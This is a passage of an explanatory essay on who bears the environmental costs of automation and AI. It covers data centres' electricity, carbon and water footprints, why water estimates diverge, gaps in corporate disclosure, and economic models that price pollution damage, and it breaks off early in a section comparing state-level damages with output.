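# Who Bears the Environmental Costs of Automation

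## What automation takes from the environment, and what it means to bear the cost

Automation is the use of machines, including software and AI, to do work that people did before. A combine harvester that replaces a gang of reapers is automation, and so is a chatbot that answers questions bank clerks used to answer. Firms automate mainly for the productivity gain: more output from the same labour, or from the same labour and capital together. If a clerk who closed ten cases an hour closes fourteen with software, the gain is four cases an hour.

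Machines also need electricity, metal, water and land, and supplying these does damage. Some of that damage is an externality, a cost (or a benefit) that falls on someone who is not party to the transaction that causes it. The bank pays the chatbot's supplier and the supplier pays the electricity company, but none of them compensates the family downwind of the power station for its child's asthma. A tax on pollution only partly fixes this. It may lead the electricity company to burn less coal, but the money goes to the treasury rather than to the family whose child has asthma.

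### From the mine to the scrapyard

*Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a study from the United Nations University's water institute, uses 0.42 watt-hours as a conservative figure for one text prompt, such as a question to the bank's chatbot. A 10-watt LED bulb draws about that much in two and a half minutes. Dividing the study's yearly totals for ChatGPT by its number of prompts gives roughly 4 millilitres of water and a little under a fifth of a gram of carbon dioxide equivalent per prompt. Carbon dioxide equivalent measures methane and other greenhouse gases by the amount of carbon dioxide that would warm the climate as much, usually over a century.

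These figures cover only electricity. To count other impacts too, researchers use life cycle assessment, which adds up a product's impacts from raw material to disposal. The European Union's version covers sixteen kinds of impact, according to *Digitalization and environmental sustainability* (2024), a chapter from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Assessments of the digital economy mostly cover only greenhouse gases, because that is what the available data cover. More recent work on AI has begun to include water use and mineral depletion, according to *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026).

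The environmental damage from automation starts with mining. Servers need cobalt, much of it from the Democratic Republic of Congo, as well as lithium, tantalum and rare earths. Mining them destroys habitat, pollutes water and emits carbon dioxide, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The damage is harder to attribute when a material is a by-product. Gallium, which is used in certain semiconductors, comes mostly from processing bauxite for aluminium, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of a bauxite mine's damage to attribute to the chip.

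Chip factories use very pure water and harsh chemicals. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026), a review of 1,291 studies, reports that these plants withdraw millions of litres of water a day and release toxic by-products. People who make circuit boards work around lead, nickel and brominated flame retardants. Many of the leading chip plants are in Taiwan and South Korea, which are rich, so the harm from this stage does not fall only on poor countries. Estimates of its share of carbon emissions vary. The review reports that many studies attribute around 30 to 50 per cent of AI's life-cycle emissions to hardware and buildings, whereas *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) cites work that attributes more than half to manufacturing and mining.

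Power stations do the most familiar damage. Burning coal or gas releases carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, and fine particles (PM2.5, airborne specks under 2.5 micrometres across), which harm people downwind and are the main cause of death from air pollution. Many stations also evaporate water for cooling. Hydropower reservoirs lose water to the air too, and dams, wind farms and fuel crops take up land. The choice of fuel therefore changes who is harmed. Aczel and colleagues use footprints, the total carbon, water or land use assigned to an activity. By their averages, switching from coal to bioenergy (power from wood, crops and other plant matter) cuts the carbon footprint by 72 per cent, but bioenergy's water footprint is more than 30 times that of coal, and its land footprint 100 times. A switch that slightly reduces warming for everyone can therefore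 take water and farmland from the people of one area. New demand can also keep old, polluting plants open. In Virginia, the operators of the coal-fired Clover Power Station have put off its retirement until 2045 as data centres increase the need for power.

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers, often thousands of them, with their power supply and cooling. Many cool their machines by evaporating water. Water withdrawal is all the water a site takes from a river, aquifer or utility, whether or not it goes back. Water consumption is the part that does not return locally, mostly because it evaporates. If a data centre takes 100 litres from the town supply, evaporates 80 and sends 20 to the sewer, its withdrawal is 100 litres and its consumption is 80. A power station that runs river water once through its condensers may withdraw far more and consume very little. A large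 withdrawal in a dry month can still strain an aquifer or river, even if some of the water comes back later. A welding robot, unlike a chatbot, runs in a car plant, where cooling water matters less, but it depends on much the same mines, chips and power stations.

The hardware eventually becomes waste, and AI hardware does so early because firms compete to install each new generation of accelerators (the specialised chips that do most of the computing). Old servers contain gold, silver, palladium and copper worth recovering, but also lead, cadmium and mercury, which get into soil and water when people break up the equipment carelessly. Aczel's team projects that AI infrastructure could produce up to 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030. Low-income economies with few safeguards process much of it, according to the press release that accompanied the study, UNRIC's *UN Scientists*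 (2026). That claim is plausible but hard to check because, as Tubaro points out, more than three quarters of the world's electronic waste goes undocumented.

### North and South

Global North is shorthand for high-income countries and global South for low- and middle-income countries, so Australia belongs to the North. The World Bank sets the income line, sorting economies into four groups every July by gross national income per person. A country can change groups without any change in how its people live. According to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026), Togo moved up mainly because a census led statisticians to cut its population estimate by 11.7 per cent, and Jordan mainly because they raised their estimate of the size of its economy by nearly 10 per cent.

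China is hard to place in a division between North and South. Its income per person in 2025 was $14,230, according to Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group*. That is $145 below the high-income line, so China remains a middle-income country and, by this shorthand, part of the South. Yet China and the United States together hold more than 90 per cent of the world's AI-specialised computing capacity. China also emits more carbon dioxide each year than any other country, and its electricity is about a fifth more carbon-intensive than the world average. Any statistic that compares North and South therefore depends heavily on where China is counted. The South looks like a large polluter and a large owner of machines if it includes China, but much more like a supplier of minerals that hosts little computing if it doesn't.

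### Harm caused and harm suffered

The phrase "the global North's externalities" can mean either the harms that the North's machines cause anywhere in the world or the harms that people in the North suffer, no matter whose machines cause them. These overlap only where machines that serve the North harm people who live there.

| | People in the North suffer | People in the South suffer |
|---|---|---|
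| Machines that serve the North | Data centres crowd the Irish grid | Mines in Argentina supply American industry |
| Machines that serve the South | Carbon dioxide from a Chinese coal plant also warms Europe | Particles from the same plant drift over Chinese towns |

A rich country can bear much of the burden itself. In Ireland, data centres used 21 per cent of metered electricity in 2023, up from 5 per cent in 2015, and the grid operator has paused approvals for new connections around Dublin until 2028. Tubaro argues that the countries that lead in AI should answer for the damage because they create the demand, and that most of the damage happens elsewhere. Her two case studies are Argentina and Madagascar. Madagascar sends raw materials to Japan and South Korea, and sells France data work, the labelling and checking that AI training depends on. The cases trace real trade routes, but she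 draws them from existing publications and official statistics, and describes her analysis as primarily conceptual. She does not measure how the damage divides between North and South.

The word "serve" is also ambiguous when a machine, its owner and its customers are in different countries. A coal plant in China may power a factory that makes goods for European shops, and a data centre in Mexico may process queries from Texas. An analyst can assign the harm to the country where the machine stands, the country of the firm that owns it, or the country of the final customer. Each rule is defensible, and the choice can change which country is assigned a given tonne of carbon dioxide.

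### Four ways of dividing the bearers

Comparing countries is a crude way to see who bears the environmental costs of automation, because a mine or server hall affects its neighbours differently from people a hundred miles away in the same country. Aczel and colleagues observe that countries hosting large computing clusters tend to gain jobs, tax revenue and strategic influence, while communities near the sites may face water stress and air pollution.

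Richer households lose less from the same pollution because they can afford bottled water, an air filter or a house somewhere else, and a loss of a hundred dollars means more to a poor family than to a rich one. Poor people often live closer to pollution, since land beside a smelter is cheap, but Ashburn, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, is in one of the richest counties in the United States.

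The environmental harm also falls on future generations, because some of the carbon dioxide that a power station emits today will still be warming the planet centuries from now. UNCTAD appeals to intergenerational equity, the idea that development now should not jeopardise the opportunities of people who come later. Those people cannot bargain or sue, but they may inherit the productivity gains and be richer than people are now, which is one reason economists disagree about how heavily to count their losses.

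Other species also bear costs, and no payment can compensate an animal for a lost wetland. Most economic accounts include wildlife only to the extent that people value it, for food, for clean water, or because they would pay to keep a species alive. Luna Carmeno and her co-authors list biodiversity among the impacts that studies of AI rarely consider.

A mine that drains a desert aquifer can harm a poor village, the villagers' grandchildren and the birds on the nearby salt lake. An account that groups people only by country will show a single, probably small, loss to one country.

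### Small beside the gains, or hidden in the total

People who study these environmental harms disagree about how much they matter. Some think the harms are small compared with the gains. Data centres used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and a single automated task does very little harm. Higher output raises incomes, and richer societies can pay for medicine, water treatment and cleaner power. The machines can also cut pollution directly, for example by helping grid operators match supply to demand. Even researchers who warn about the harms accept part of this argument. Kaveh Madani, who directs the UN University institute, called its study "not a case against artificial intelligence". The Consumers Association of Penang's *AI is Threatening Natural Resources for Billions, UN Scientists Warn* (2026), a digest of press reports, also says that AI will not exhaust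 the world's water or electricity, though badly planned data centres could run into local shortages.

In the review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues, 82 per cent of the environmental studies present AI's effects as positive. This figure reflects authors' outlook, not net benefit, and it comes mostly from studies of single applications, many of them tools that engineers built to save energy. Of the single-application studies, 92 per cent are positive, compared with 53 per cent of studies of wider consequences, such as people using more of something once it gets cheaper.

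The opposing view is that the total doesn't show who is harmed. Suppose automation brings a gain worth 100 to firms and customers in one country and does damage worth 10 to a town in another. The total is a gain of 90, and measuring it more accurately won't show that the town lost. UNCTAD holds that developing countries bear the brunt of digitalisation's environmental costs while reaping fewer of its benefits, since they export cheap raw materials and import expensive devices and, increasingly, digital waste. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) reach a similar conclusion about marginalised communities in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an assessment from the German Informatics Society, where all three work. It is a narrative review with six interviews, which they present as illustration, so it is good evidence of how harm can move from one place to another but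 not of how much falls on whom.

Both views can be true of the same machine. In practice, they differ on whether the local damage is severe for the people it affects, whether those people share in the gains, and whether a gain that could pay for the damage still counts as a gain if nobody compensates them.

### Why the recent evidence is mostly about computing

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, data centres have grown fast enough to worry electricity planners, and the growing scale of language models has driven much of the research. Computing is also easier to see than other automation. A data centre has an address, a grid connection and often a water permit, while a factory robot draws its power through the same meter as the lights and the paint shop. Even so, by one estimate in Luna Carmeno's review, 84 per cent of the use of leading language models involved models whose developers had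 disclosed nothing about their environmental impact. The amount of attention a harm receives also doesn't closely match its size. Coal-fired industry has been doing damage for two centuries, and even within the AI literature, 72 per cent of environmental studies deal with energy or carbon dioxide and under 5 per cent with water.

Researchers have studied this question in several ways. Footprint accounts add up electricity, carbon and water. Damage models put a price on pollution, and attribution studies estimate how much of an observed harm particular emitters caused. Researchers use utility records and local cases to study drinking water, and satellites and statistical comparisons to study what changes around machines once they are running. They use supply-chain models and fieldwork to study mines, wildlife and waste. They study the gains from automation through workplace experiments and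 firm statistics, and have built a few whole-economy models to weigh gains and harms together.

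## Footprint accounts: electricity, carbon and water

Analysts calculate almost every published total for computing's carbon or water footprint by estimating how much electricity the machines use and multiplying it by the intensity of the grid that supplies them, meaning the average carbon dioxide, water or land per kilowatt-hour. Some add the water that evaporates at the data centre, and a few add a share of the damage from making the hardware.

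Suppose a firm runs 1,000 AI chips for 100 hours, each drawing 700 watts. The chips use 70,000 kilowatt-hours. Fans, pumps and lights also use power, and engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness, the site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. If the ratio is 1.2, the site uses 84,000 kilowatt-hours. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the carbon footprint is 33.6 tonnes. If the power stations consume 4.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, generating the electricity also consumes 378,000 litres off-site.

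Water usage effectiveness is the number of litres of water a site consumes on-site per kilowatt-hour of computing. *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the Pacific Institute, a US water research group, gives a modelled average of 0.36 for American data centres in 2023 and about 1.8 for those that specialise in AI. At those rates, the job would consume 25,200 litres in an average data centre and about 126,000 in one that specialises in AI. Outsiders rarely know which grid or cooling system a job ran on, so they use averages, and their results depend heavily on which averages they choose.

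### The totals for 2025

Aczel and colleagues estimate that the world's data centres used 448 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours), a little more than Saudi Arabia. They multiply this by global average intensities to get 189 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 4.5 trillion litres of water and 6,900 square kilometres of land. Per kilowatt-hour, that is about 0.42 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, 10 litres of water and 154 square centimetres of land, roughly the area of a postcard.

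The projection for 2030 is 945 terawatt-hours of electricity, 399 million tonnes of carbon emissions, 9.3 trillion litres of water and 14,500 square kilometres of land. The carbon, water and land footprints per unit of electricity are practically the same as for 2025, so the projection is the 2025 calculation with 2.1 times the electricity. It doesn't account for a cleaner grid, so the carbon figure will probably be too high if wind and solar power keep growing.

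An average carbon intensity also doesn't measure the emissions a new data centre adds. It spreads the whole grid's emissions across all customers, but the extra power for a new customer comes from whichever plants can supply more, which may be old coal plants like the one at Clover in Virginia.

If AI accounts for 20 per cent of the 2025 totals, its share is about 90 terawatt-hours, 38 million tonnes and 900 billion litres. Aczel's team estimates a slightly higher 93 terawatt-hours, which gives 40 million tonnes and just over 900 billion litres.

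De Vries-Gao (2025), in *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, started from the hardware instead. He took an earlier estimate that AI systems drew 9.4 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and could draw 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Over a year, that is 82 to 201 terawatt-hours. He multiplied this by 0.396 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the average implied by the International Energy Agency's figures for data centres, and got 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes. His water range is 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres, or about 3.8 litres per kilowatt-hour. Actual electricity use probably fell within the range, because the low end assumes that AI's power draw did not grow during 2025 and the high end assumes that it was at its December level from January onwards.

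The carbon estimate from Aczel's team falls near the bottom of his range because they assign less electricity to AI. Their water estimate is above the top of his range, even though his top figure assumes more than twice as much electricity. With his intensities, their 93 terawatt-hours would produce 37 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and consume 353 billion litres of water. Their own carbon estimate differs from that by less than a tenth, but their water estimate is more than two and a half times as high.

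### Why the water estimates spread so widely

Other estimates follow the same pattern. De Vries-Gao compares his figures with those from the International Energy Agency, Meta's sustainability report and a study of American data centres in 2018 by Siddik, Shehabi and Marston. The table gives them all per kilowatt-hour, excluding on-site cooling.

| Estimate | Water at the power station (litres per kWh) | Carbon dioxide (kg per kWh) |
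|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency, world, 2023 for water and 2024 for carbon | 1.04 | 0.40 |
| De Vries-Gao, US sites of Apple, Google and Meta, 2023 | 3.40 | 0.36 |
| Meta, whole company, 2024 | 3.92 | 0.32 |
| Siddik, Shehabi and Marston, US, 2018 | 5.3 | 0.44 |
| Aczel and colleagues, world, 2025 | 10 | 0.42 |

The highest water figure is nearly ten times the lowest. The carbon figures differ by no more than a factor of two, even including a preprint's 0.55 kilograms for American data centres, which de Vries-Gao sets aside because the preprint does not explain why it is so high.

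The carbon emitted per kilowatt-hour depends mostly on how much coal and gas a grid burns. The water consumed depends on how each plant cools itself and, above all, on whether the grid has dams, because reservoirs lose water to evaporation and analysts attribute some or all of that loss to the electricity. Among the American grids that supply Apple, Google and Meta, carbon intensity ranges from 0.17 to 0.46 kilograms per kilowatt-hour (less than threefold), while water intensity ranges from 0.68 to 11.98 litres (nearly eighteenfold). In 2023, Meta's site at Prineville, Oregon, in the hydropower-rich Northwest, used a third more electricity than its site at Fort Worth, Texas. De Vries-Gao estimates that generating Prineville's electricity consumed 15.5 billion litres of water, compared with 0.7 billion for Fort Worth's.

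The estimates therefore depend on where the analyst assumes the machines are. A global average gives weight to countries such as Brazil, which has few data centres but whose grid uses nearly three times as much water per kilowatt-hour as the world average. The United States has nearly half of the world's data centres. Aczel and colleagues list it among places whose water intensity is 43 to 66 per cent below the global average, which would mean roughly 3.4 to 5.7 litres per kilowatt-hour. De Vries-Gao's figure of 3.4 is at the bottom of that range, so much of the disagreement disappears once both calculations use American grids. The carbon estimates change much less, because the American grid's carbon intensity is only 18 per cent below the global average.

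The lower water figure is probably more accurate for AI, which runs mostly in the United States and China, though de Vries-Gao's sample contains no Chinese site. He also makes a good case that the International Energy Agency's figure is too low. At 3.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, generating the power for the world's data centres in 2023 would have consumed about 1,225 billion litres, compared with the agency's figure of 373 billion.

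### Water at the site and water at the power station

American data centres directly consume 17 to 19 billion gallons of water a year (64 to 72 billion litres), mostly for cooling, according to Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers*. Generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons (about 800 billion litres) in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. That is about twelve times the direct consumption.

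*The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, estimates that the two together account for less than 1 per cent of American water consumption. It also points out that the laboratory left out power that data centres generate themselves and power they buy under long-term contracts. The first omission is becoming more serious because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all plan to build gas plants, according to Latitude Media, which covers the energy industry.

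The ratio of indirect to direct water use is not always twelve to one. Cooley and Shimabuku found estimates from 2.4 to 12, and Meta's own figures for 2024 give about 23, partly because its sites evaporate so little water. Google's total direct water use is 0.96 litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and Meta's is 0.17. A company can lower its direct use by cooling with air or sealed loops, but these systems may need more electricity and so more water at the power station. By the American averages, a cooling system that used no water on site would still raise total consumption if it increased the site's electricity use by more than about 8 per cent.

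Adding the water used on site to the water used by power stations also hides where each comes from, which matters to a town. Cooley and Shimabuku collected records for 65 large facilities and found that 76 per cent of the water they withdrew was drinkable, mostly from municipal systems. Power stations often draw on rivers and reservoirs that may be far away. On-site use, though smaller, can therefore put more pressure on household supply, especially on hot days, when, according to *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), many public water systems lack the capacity to meet large data centres' peak demand.

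Counting the water used to make hardware changes the proportions again. The International Energy Agency attributes about 8 per cent of data centres' water use to equipment manufacturing. *Most new U.S. AI data centers are being built in drought zones* (James, 2026) reports an analysis in which cooling makes up about 4 per cent of AI's water footprint, and chip factories and power generation make up the rest. De Vries-Gao leaves out manufacturing.

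### Seven states and the cities of California

*American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026), a September 2026 story on the technology site TechRadar, repeated a claim that data centres in seven states use more water than all the cities in California. According to its summary line, they "consume" 10.4 million acre-feet. An acre-foot, the water needed to cover an acre one foot deep, is about 326,000 gallons.

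Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors on sustainability, studied seven states that together host about half of American data centres (Virginia, Texas, California, Illinois, Georgia, Ohio and Arizona) for its August report, *Water Behind the Watts*. Ceres wrote in its summary, reprinted in Maven's Notebook's *Water Behind the Watts* (2026), that data centres "depend on" about 3.4 trillion gallons of freshwater a year for their electricity. According to a digest from the Water Education Foundation, Bloomberg Law converted this to 10.4 million acre-feet and compared it with California's average urban demand, which the state's Legislative Analyst's Office puts at 8 million acre-feet. The conversion is correct, but the word "consume" is misleading here, because the 3.4 trillion gallons are withdrawals, as Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* makes clear, and a power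 station can return most of what it withdraws.

Several comparisons show that the figure can't be consumption:

- It is 16 times Berkeley Lab's estimate of the water consumed to power every data centre in the country, although it covers only about half of them.
- It is nearly three times the water footprint that Aczel's team calculates for all the world's data centres.
- It is about 29 times what the gas, coal and nuclear plants of Texas consumed in 2024 for all their customers. That was 116 billion gallons, by a Sierra Club analysis reported in Axios' *Texas power plants use more water than data centers* (2026).

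California alone accounts for almost 1.4 trillion gallons of the total. Most of this is probably water that ran through hydropower turbines and continued downstream. Facilities Dive, a trade publication, attributes the figure to evaporation from hydropower reservoirs, but evaporation can explain only a little of it. Even at 11.98 litres per kilowatt-hour, the highest American intensity in de Vries-Gao's tables, consuming that much water would take about 440 terawatt-hours of electricity. All the data centres in the United States used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023.

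The headline comparison reverses when water consumption is counted. Berkeley Lab's direct and indirect figures total 228 billion gallons for the whole country, or 0.7 million acre-feet, less than a tenth of California's urban demand. This slightly overstates the gap, because cities return some of their water through sewers and the estimate dates from 2023. But even if the totals double by 2028, as the laboratory expected, they would still be far below the demand of California's cities.

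Withdrawals do matter for Ceres's purpose. A plant that needs a river to cool its condensers may have to cut output when the river runs low, and Ceres found that 66 per cent of the water-using plants in its states were exposed to medium-high or worse water stress. Its total is still rough, because only 194 of more than 1,400 power plants reported their water use and Ceres applied standard factors to the rest. It then assigned water to data centres by their share of each state's electricity use, although power crosses state lines. Cooley and Shimabuku warn that "water use" has no standard definition and that published figures often don't specify whether they mean withdrawal or consumption, and the Californian headline is an example of the resulting confusion.

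### What companies disclose

Better company data would settle many of these disputes. De Vries-Gao reviewed the environmental reporting of eleven technology companies and found that none reports AI separately from its other computing. ByteDance and the cloud company CoreWeave publish no environmental reports. Amazon reports 17.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from purchased electricity, the most of any company he examined, but not how much electricity it bought.

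Of these companies, only Meta reports the water behind its purchased electricity: 72.2 billion litres in 2024, against 3.1 billion consumed directly. Google leaves this water out of its estimate of the water its Gemini model uses because, it says, it "does not fully control" how power stations use water. De Vries-Gao replies that this water use is a direct consequence of Google's demand for electricity. For the same reason, he notes, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main standard for corporate carbon accounts, already requires companies to report the emissions from the electricity they use. Amazon told Latitude Media that it tracks the water behind its electricity but has not published the figure because the industry has no common method.

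Voluntary reporting also makes the existing figures hard to add together. A Truthout review of six companies found that each reports different statistics. Public records fill few of the gaps. Researchers who looked for environmental reviews of California's data centres found almost none, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news site, partly because projects below certain thresholds can avoid a full review. Fortune (2026) reports that Google paid for a city's lawsuit against a newspaper that had requested water figures, which the city argued were a trade secret.

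Analysts fill the gaps with assumptions, some more reliable than others. Google publishes each data centre's water consumption but not its electricity use, so de Vries-Gao estimated electricity from water by assuming that every site consumes 1.04 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing. This works well for all the American sites together, with implied emissions of 7.2 million tonnes against the 6.9 million Google reports for North America. It can fail badly for a single site. Google's data centre in Storey County, Nevada, consumed only 757 cubic metres of water in 2023, so the method gives it an average draw of about 90 kilowatts, less than one rack of recent AI servers can use. The site more likely uses very little water for cooling, so the estimate is almost useless to a county that wants to know its own data centre's footprint.

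The same problem affects individual AI models. *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) lists ten models or model families released between 2020 and 2024. Developers had disclosed training emissions for four of them. Raza's team estimated emissions for another five and could give no figure for the last. Where developers disclose only how long the chips ran, the team assumes that each chip draws 60 to 80 per cent of its rated power. For GPT-4 they estimate 4,240 to 18,870 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 76 to 170 million litres of water. Aczel and colleagues give higher figures for the same model, about 25,000 tonnes and roughly 600 million litres, both above the ranges Raza's team gives. OpenAI has published no electricity figure that could show which estimates are closer.

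### Comparisons with drinking water in Africa

Aczel's team equates the 9.3 trillion litres projected for 2030 with the annual domestic water needs of all 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa. At 20 litres per person per day, 1.3 billion people do need about 9.5 trillion litres a year, but 20 litres is a bare minimum. An American uses about 300 litres a day at home, and at that rate the same water would supply about 85 million people.

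The 9.3 trillion litres of water projected for 2030 is for all data centres, including those that stream films and store email. UNRIC's press release attributes all of it to AI, announcing that AI's water use will match the needs of 1.3 billion people by then. The underlying study attributes 40 per cent of data centres' electricity that year to AI. The same share of the water is 3.7 trillion litres, or the minimum needs of about 500 million people. With de Vries-Gao's water intensity, the number falls to just under 200 million people, less than a sixth of the press release's figure.

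The comparison also wrongly suggests that data centres take water from Africans. Water that evaporates from a reservoir in Oregon would never have reached a household in Malawi, and Aczel and colleagues themselves describe Africa as virtually absent from the map of AI data centres. Africans without safe water mostly lack wells, pipes and treatment works. The comparison may still fairly show how unequally the world's resources are used.

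Comparisons that make the water footprint of data centres look small also ignore where the water comes from. Technology companies point out that Americans use 3.2 trillion gallons of water a year on their lawns, roughly fourteen times what Berkeley Lab estimates for data centres and the generation of their electricity. The comparison is accurate, but it doesn't help a town whose wells are falling. A footprint counts a litre from Lake Michigan the same as a litre from an Arizona aquifer, though losing the second is far more likely to leave people short of water.

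## Models that put a price on pollution

A footprint records how much carbon, water or land an activity uses, but not how much harm it does. The harm from air pollution depends heavily on location. A tonne of sulphur dioxide kills more people if the wind carries it over Chicago than over the Nevada desert. Economists therefore estimate how many people an industry's air pollution kills, put a price on the deaths, and add a price for the damage its greenhouse gases do to the climate. The total is the industry's gross external damages, before subtracting anything it pays for the harm, such as the cost of emission permits.

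The most detailed estimate for data centres is in Muller's *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (2026), which prices the pollution from the power stations that supplied about 2,800 American sites in 2025.

### From a kilowatt-hour to a dollar

He first estimates each site's annual electricity use. A commercial database lists the power that the site's computers draw, and he multiplies this by the site's power usage effectiveness, the 8,760 hours in a year and a load factor of 55 per cent. The load factor accounts for sites rarely running at full capacity. A site with 10 megawatts of computing and a power usage effectiveness of 1.2 would use about 58,000 megawatt-hours a year.

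He estimates a data centre's pollution from its electricity use, based on the grid regions of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). He divides the emissions of a region's power stations by all the electricity the region generates, including nuclear, wind and solar power, and multiplies the result by the electricity the data centre uses.

A model called AP4 then estimates how much this pollution raises the concentration of fine particles in every county. Power stations emit some particles directly, but others form in the air from sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and other gases, often a long way downwind. For each age group in each county, the model calculates

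extra deaths = population × normal death rate × (1 − e^(−β × ΔPM))

where ΔPM is the rise in fine particles and β measures how strongly death rates respond to them. Suppose a county has a million people, 10,000 of whom die in a normal year. If particles rise by 0.1 micrograms per cubic metre and β is 0.006, the formula gives six extra deaths. Muller takes β from a long-running American Cancer Society study. He leaves out illness because deaths make up most of the damage, and because someone who goes to hospital with asthma and later dies of it might count twice.

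The last step is to price the deaths using the value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower that risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer the figure from surveys and from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. Muller applies $10 million, formerly EPA's preferred value, to people of every age and income, so the six deaths would count as $60 million.

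Analysts often scale the value they assign to a death to a country's income. *Substantial differences in source contributions to carbon emissions and health damage*, a study of China, uses $1.33 million per death, so one American death in Muller's accounts counts as much as seven or eight Chinese deaths in the study. This follows from how the value is defined, since poorer people can pay less for safety, but it means the same number of deaths counts as less damage in a poorer country. Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, notes that the practice raises ethical concerns.

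### How the price of carbon rose from about $50 to $190

Greenhouse gases need a different price, because the harm from a tonne is the same wherever it comes from and lasts for centuries. The social cost of carbon is the estimated present value of all future damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In review comments that EPA (2023) published, the economist Maureen Cropper divides the calculation into four steps. Analysts project population, income and emissions, translate the emissions into changes in climate, estimate the damage, and convert future damage to its present value. They run the models with and without an extra tonne, and the difference in the present value of damage is that tonne's social cost.

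Discounting converts future damage into today's money. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as $5.20 today, and at 2 per cent as $13.80. Economists discount because money can earn a return and because later generations will probably be richer. Since much of the damage from carbon dioxide occurs far in the future, a small change in the rate greatly changes the estimated cost of that damage.

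In 2021 an American government working group put the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $51, using a 3 per cent discount rate. EPA's 2023 figure is $190, using a rate that starts at 2 per cent and declines over time. Both sets of estimates also include a value at 2.5 per cent, which rose from $76 to $120. The newer projections and damage models therefore raised the cost by a factor of about 1.6, and the lower discount rate raised it by a further factor of about 2.4. At 1.5 per cent, EPA's figure would be $340, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

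The damage estimates are less settled than EPA's single figure suggests. The agency used three damage models, and the Institute for Policy Integrity's *Technical Elements* cites their similar results as a sign of robustness. The institute's own economics director, Peter Howard, co-designed one of them. Other models differ much more. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* finds that the damage function Howard designed with Thomas Sterner gives costs a little over three times as high as one by William Nordhaus. Across both functions, three discount rates and three paths of warming, the cost ranges from $26 to $1,800 a tonne. DICE-2023, a recent version of Nordhaus's model, still produces values near the old American figure. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* reports $66 a tonne on its baseline path and $50 on the path that best balances costs and benefits.

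*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) estimated a cost of $185 per tonne of CO2, with a 5 to 95 per cent range of $44 to $413. That range is wide enough to include both official figures.

Critics call EPA's figure both too high and too low. The National Review opinion piece *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) objects that the agency tripled the damage per tonne while projecting less than a third of the emissions that the earlier analysis assumed. The objection has some merit, because an extra tonne usually does less damage in a cooler world, and DICE-2023 also gives a lower cost when emissions are lower. But the aviation study finds that the discount rate and the damage function matter more than the path of warming, and EPA changed both. EPA itself acknowledged in 2024 that its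 estimates still omit many kinds of climate damage, including the harm to health when climate change worsens air pollution. *Incorporating Air Quality Health Impacts Into the Social Cost of Carbon* (2026) proposes a way to include that harm.

The newer science is a good reason to prefer $190 to $51. But most of the increase comes from the discount rate, and evidence alone can't settle how much weight people alive now should give to harm their descendants will suffer.

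### American data centres in 2025

Muller estimates that the 2,800 data centres used about 250 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, between 5 and 6 per cent of American generation, and caused $24.6 billion of damage. Greenhouse gases account for $20 billion of this. Local air pollution accounts for the other $4.6 billion, which is equivalent to about 460 deaths a year if each is valued at $10 million. The total damage is about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average commercial electricity price of 13 cents. At these average rates, the 10-megawatt site would do about $5.7 million of damage a year, roughly three-quarters of its electricity bill.

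His estimates range from $10 billion to $33 billion. The low estimate uses a carbon price of about $50, which cuts the share from greenhouse gases to just over half. The high estimate assumes that the data centres run at 75 per cent of capacity. Assuming that deaths rise more steeply with particle pollution gives $30.7 billion. He changes one assumption at a time, so the range does not cover the best and worst cases. Combining the steeper rise in deaths with the 75 per cent running rate would give about $42 billion.

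Data centres in Texas and Virginia cause 30 per cent of the damage, and those in ten states cause 70 per cent. A fifth of the damage comes from 121 cryptocurrency mines, which use a fifth of the electricity and have little to do with automation. By the estimate he uses, AI accounts for 15 per cent of data centres' electricity, or about $3.7 billion of damage. He considers this small compared with what AI might add to output.

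Press coverage has blurred the distinction between the two kinds of harm. In the Fortune article *Data centers are dealing hidden damage to environmental and public health*, Bove (2026) describes the cost as harm to the health of Americans who live near data centres and refers to "$25 billion in health costs". But less than a fifth of the total comes from deaths due to air pollution, and many of those deaths happen far from any data centre.

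### Damage in one state, output in another

Muller compares each state's damages with the contribution of its data-processing and hosting industry to gross domestic product (GDP). The latest GDP figures are for 2024, while the damages are for 2025.

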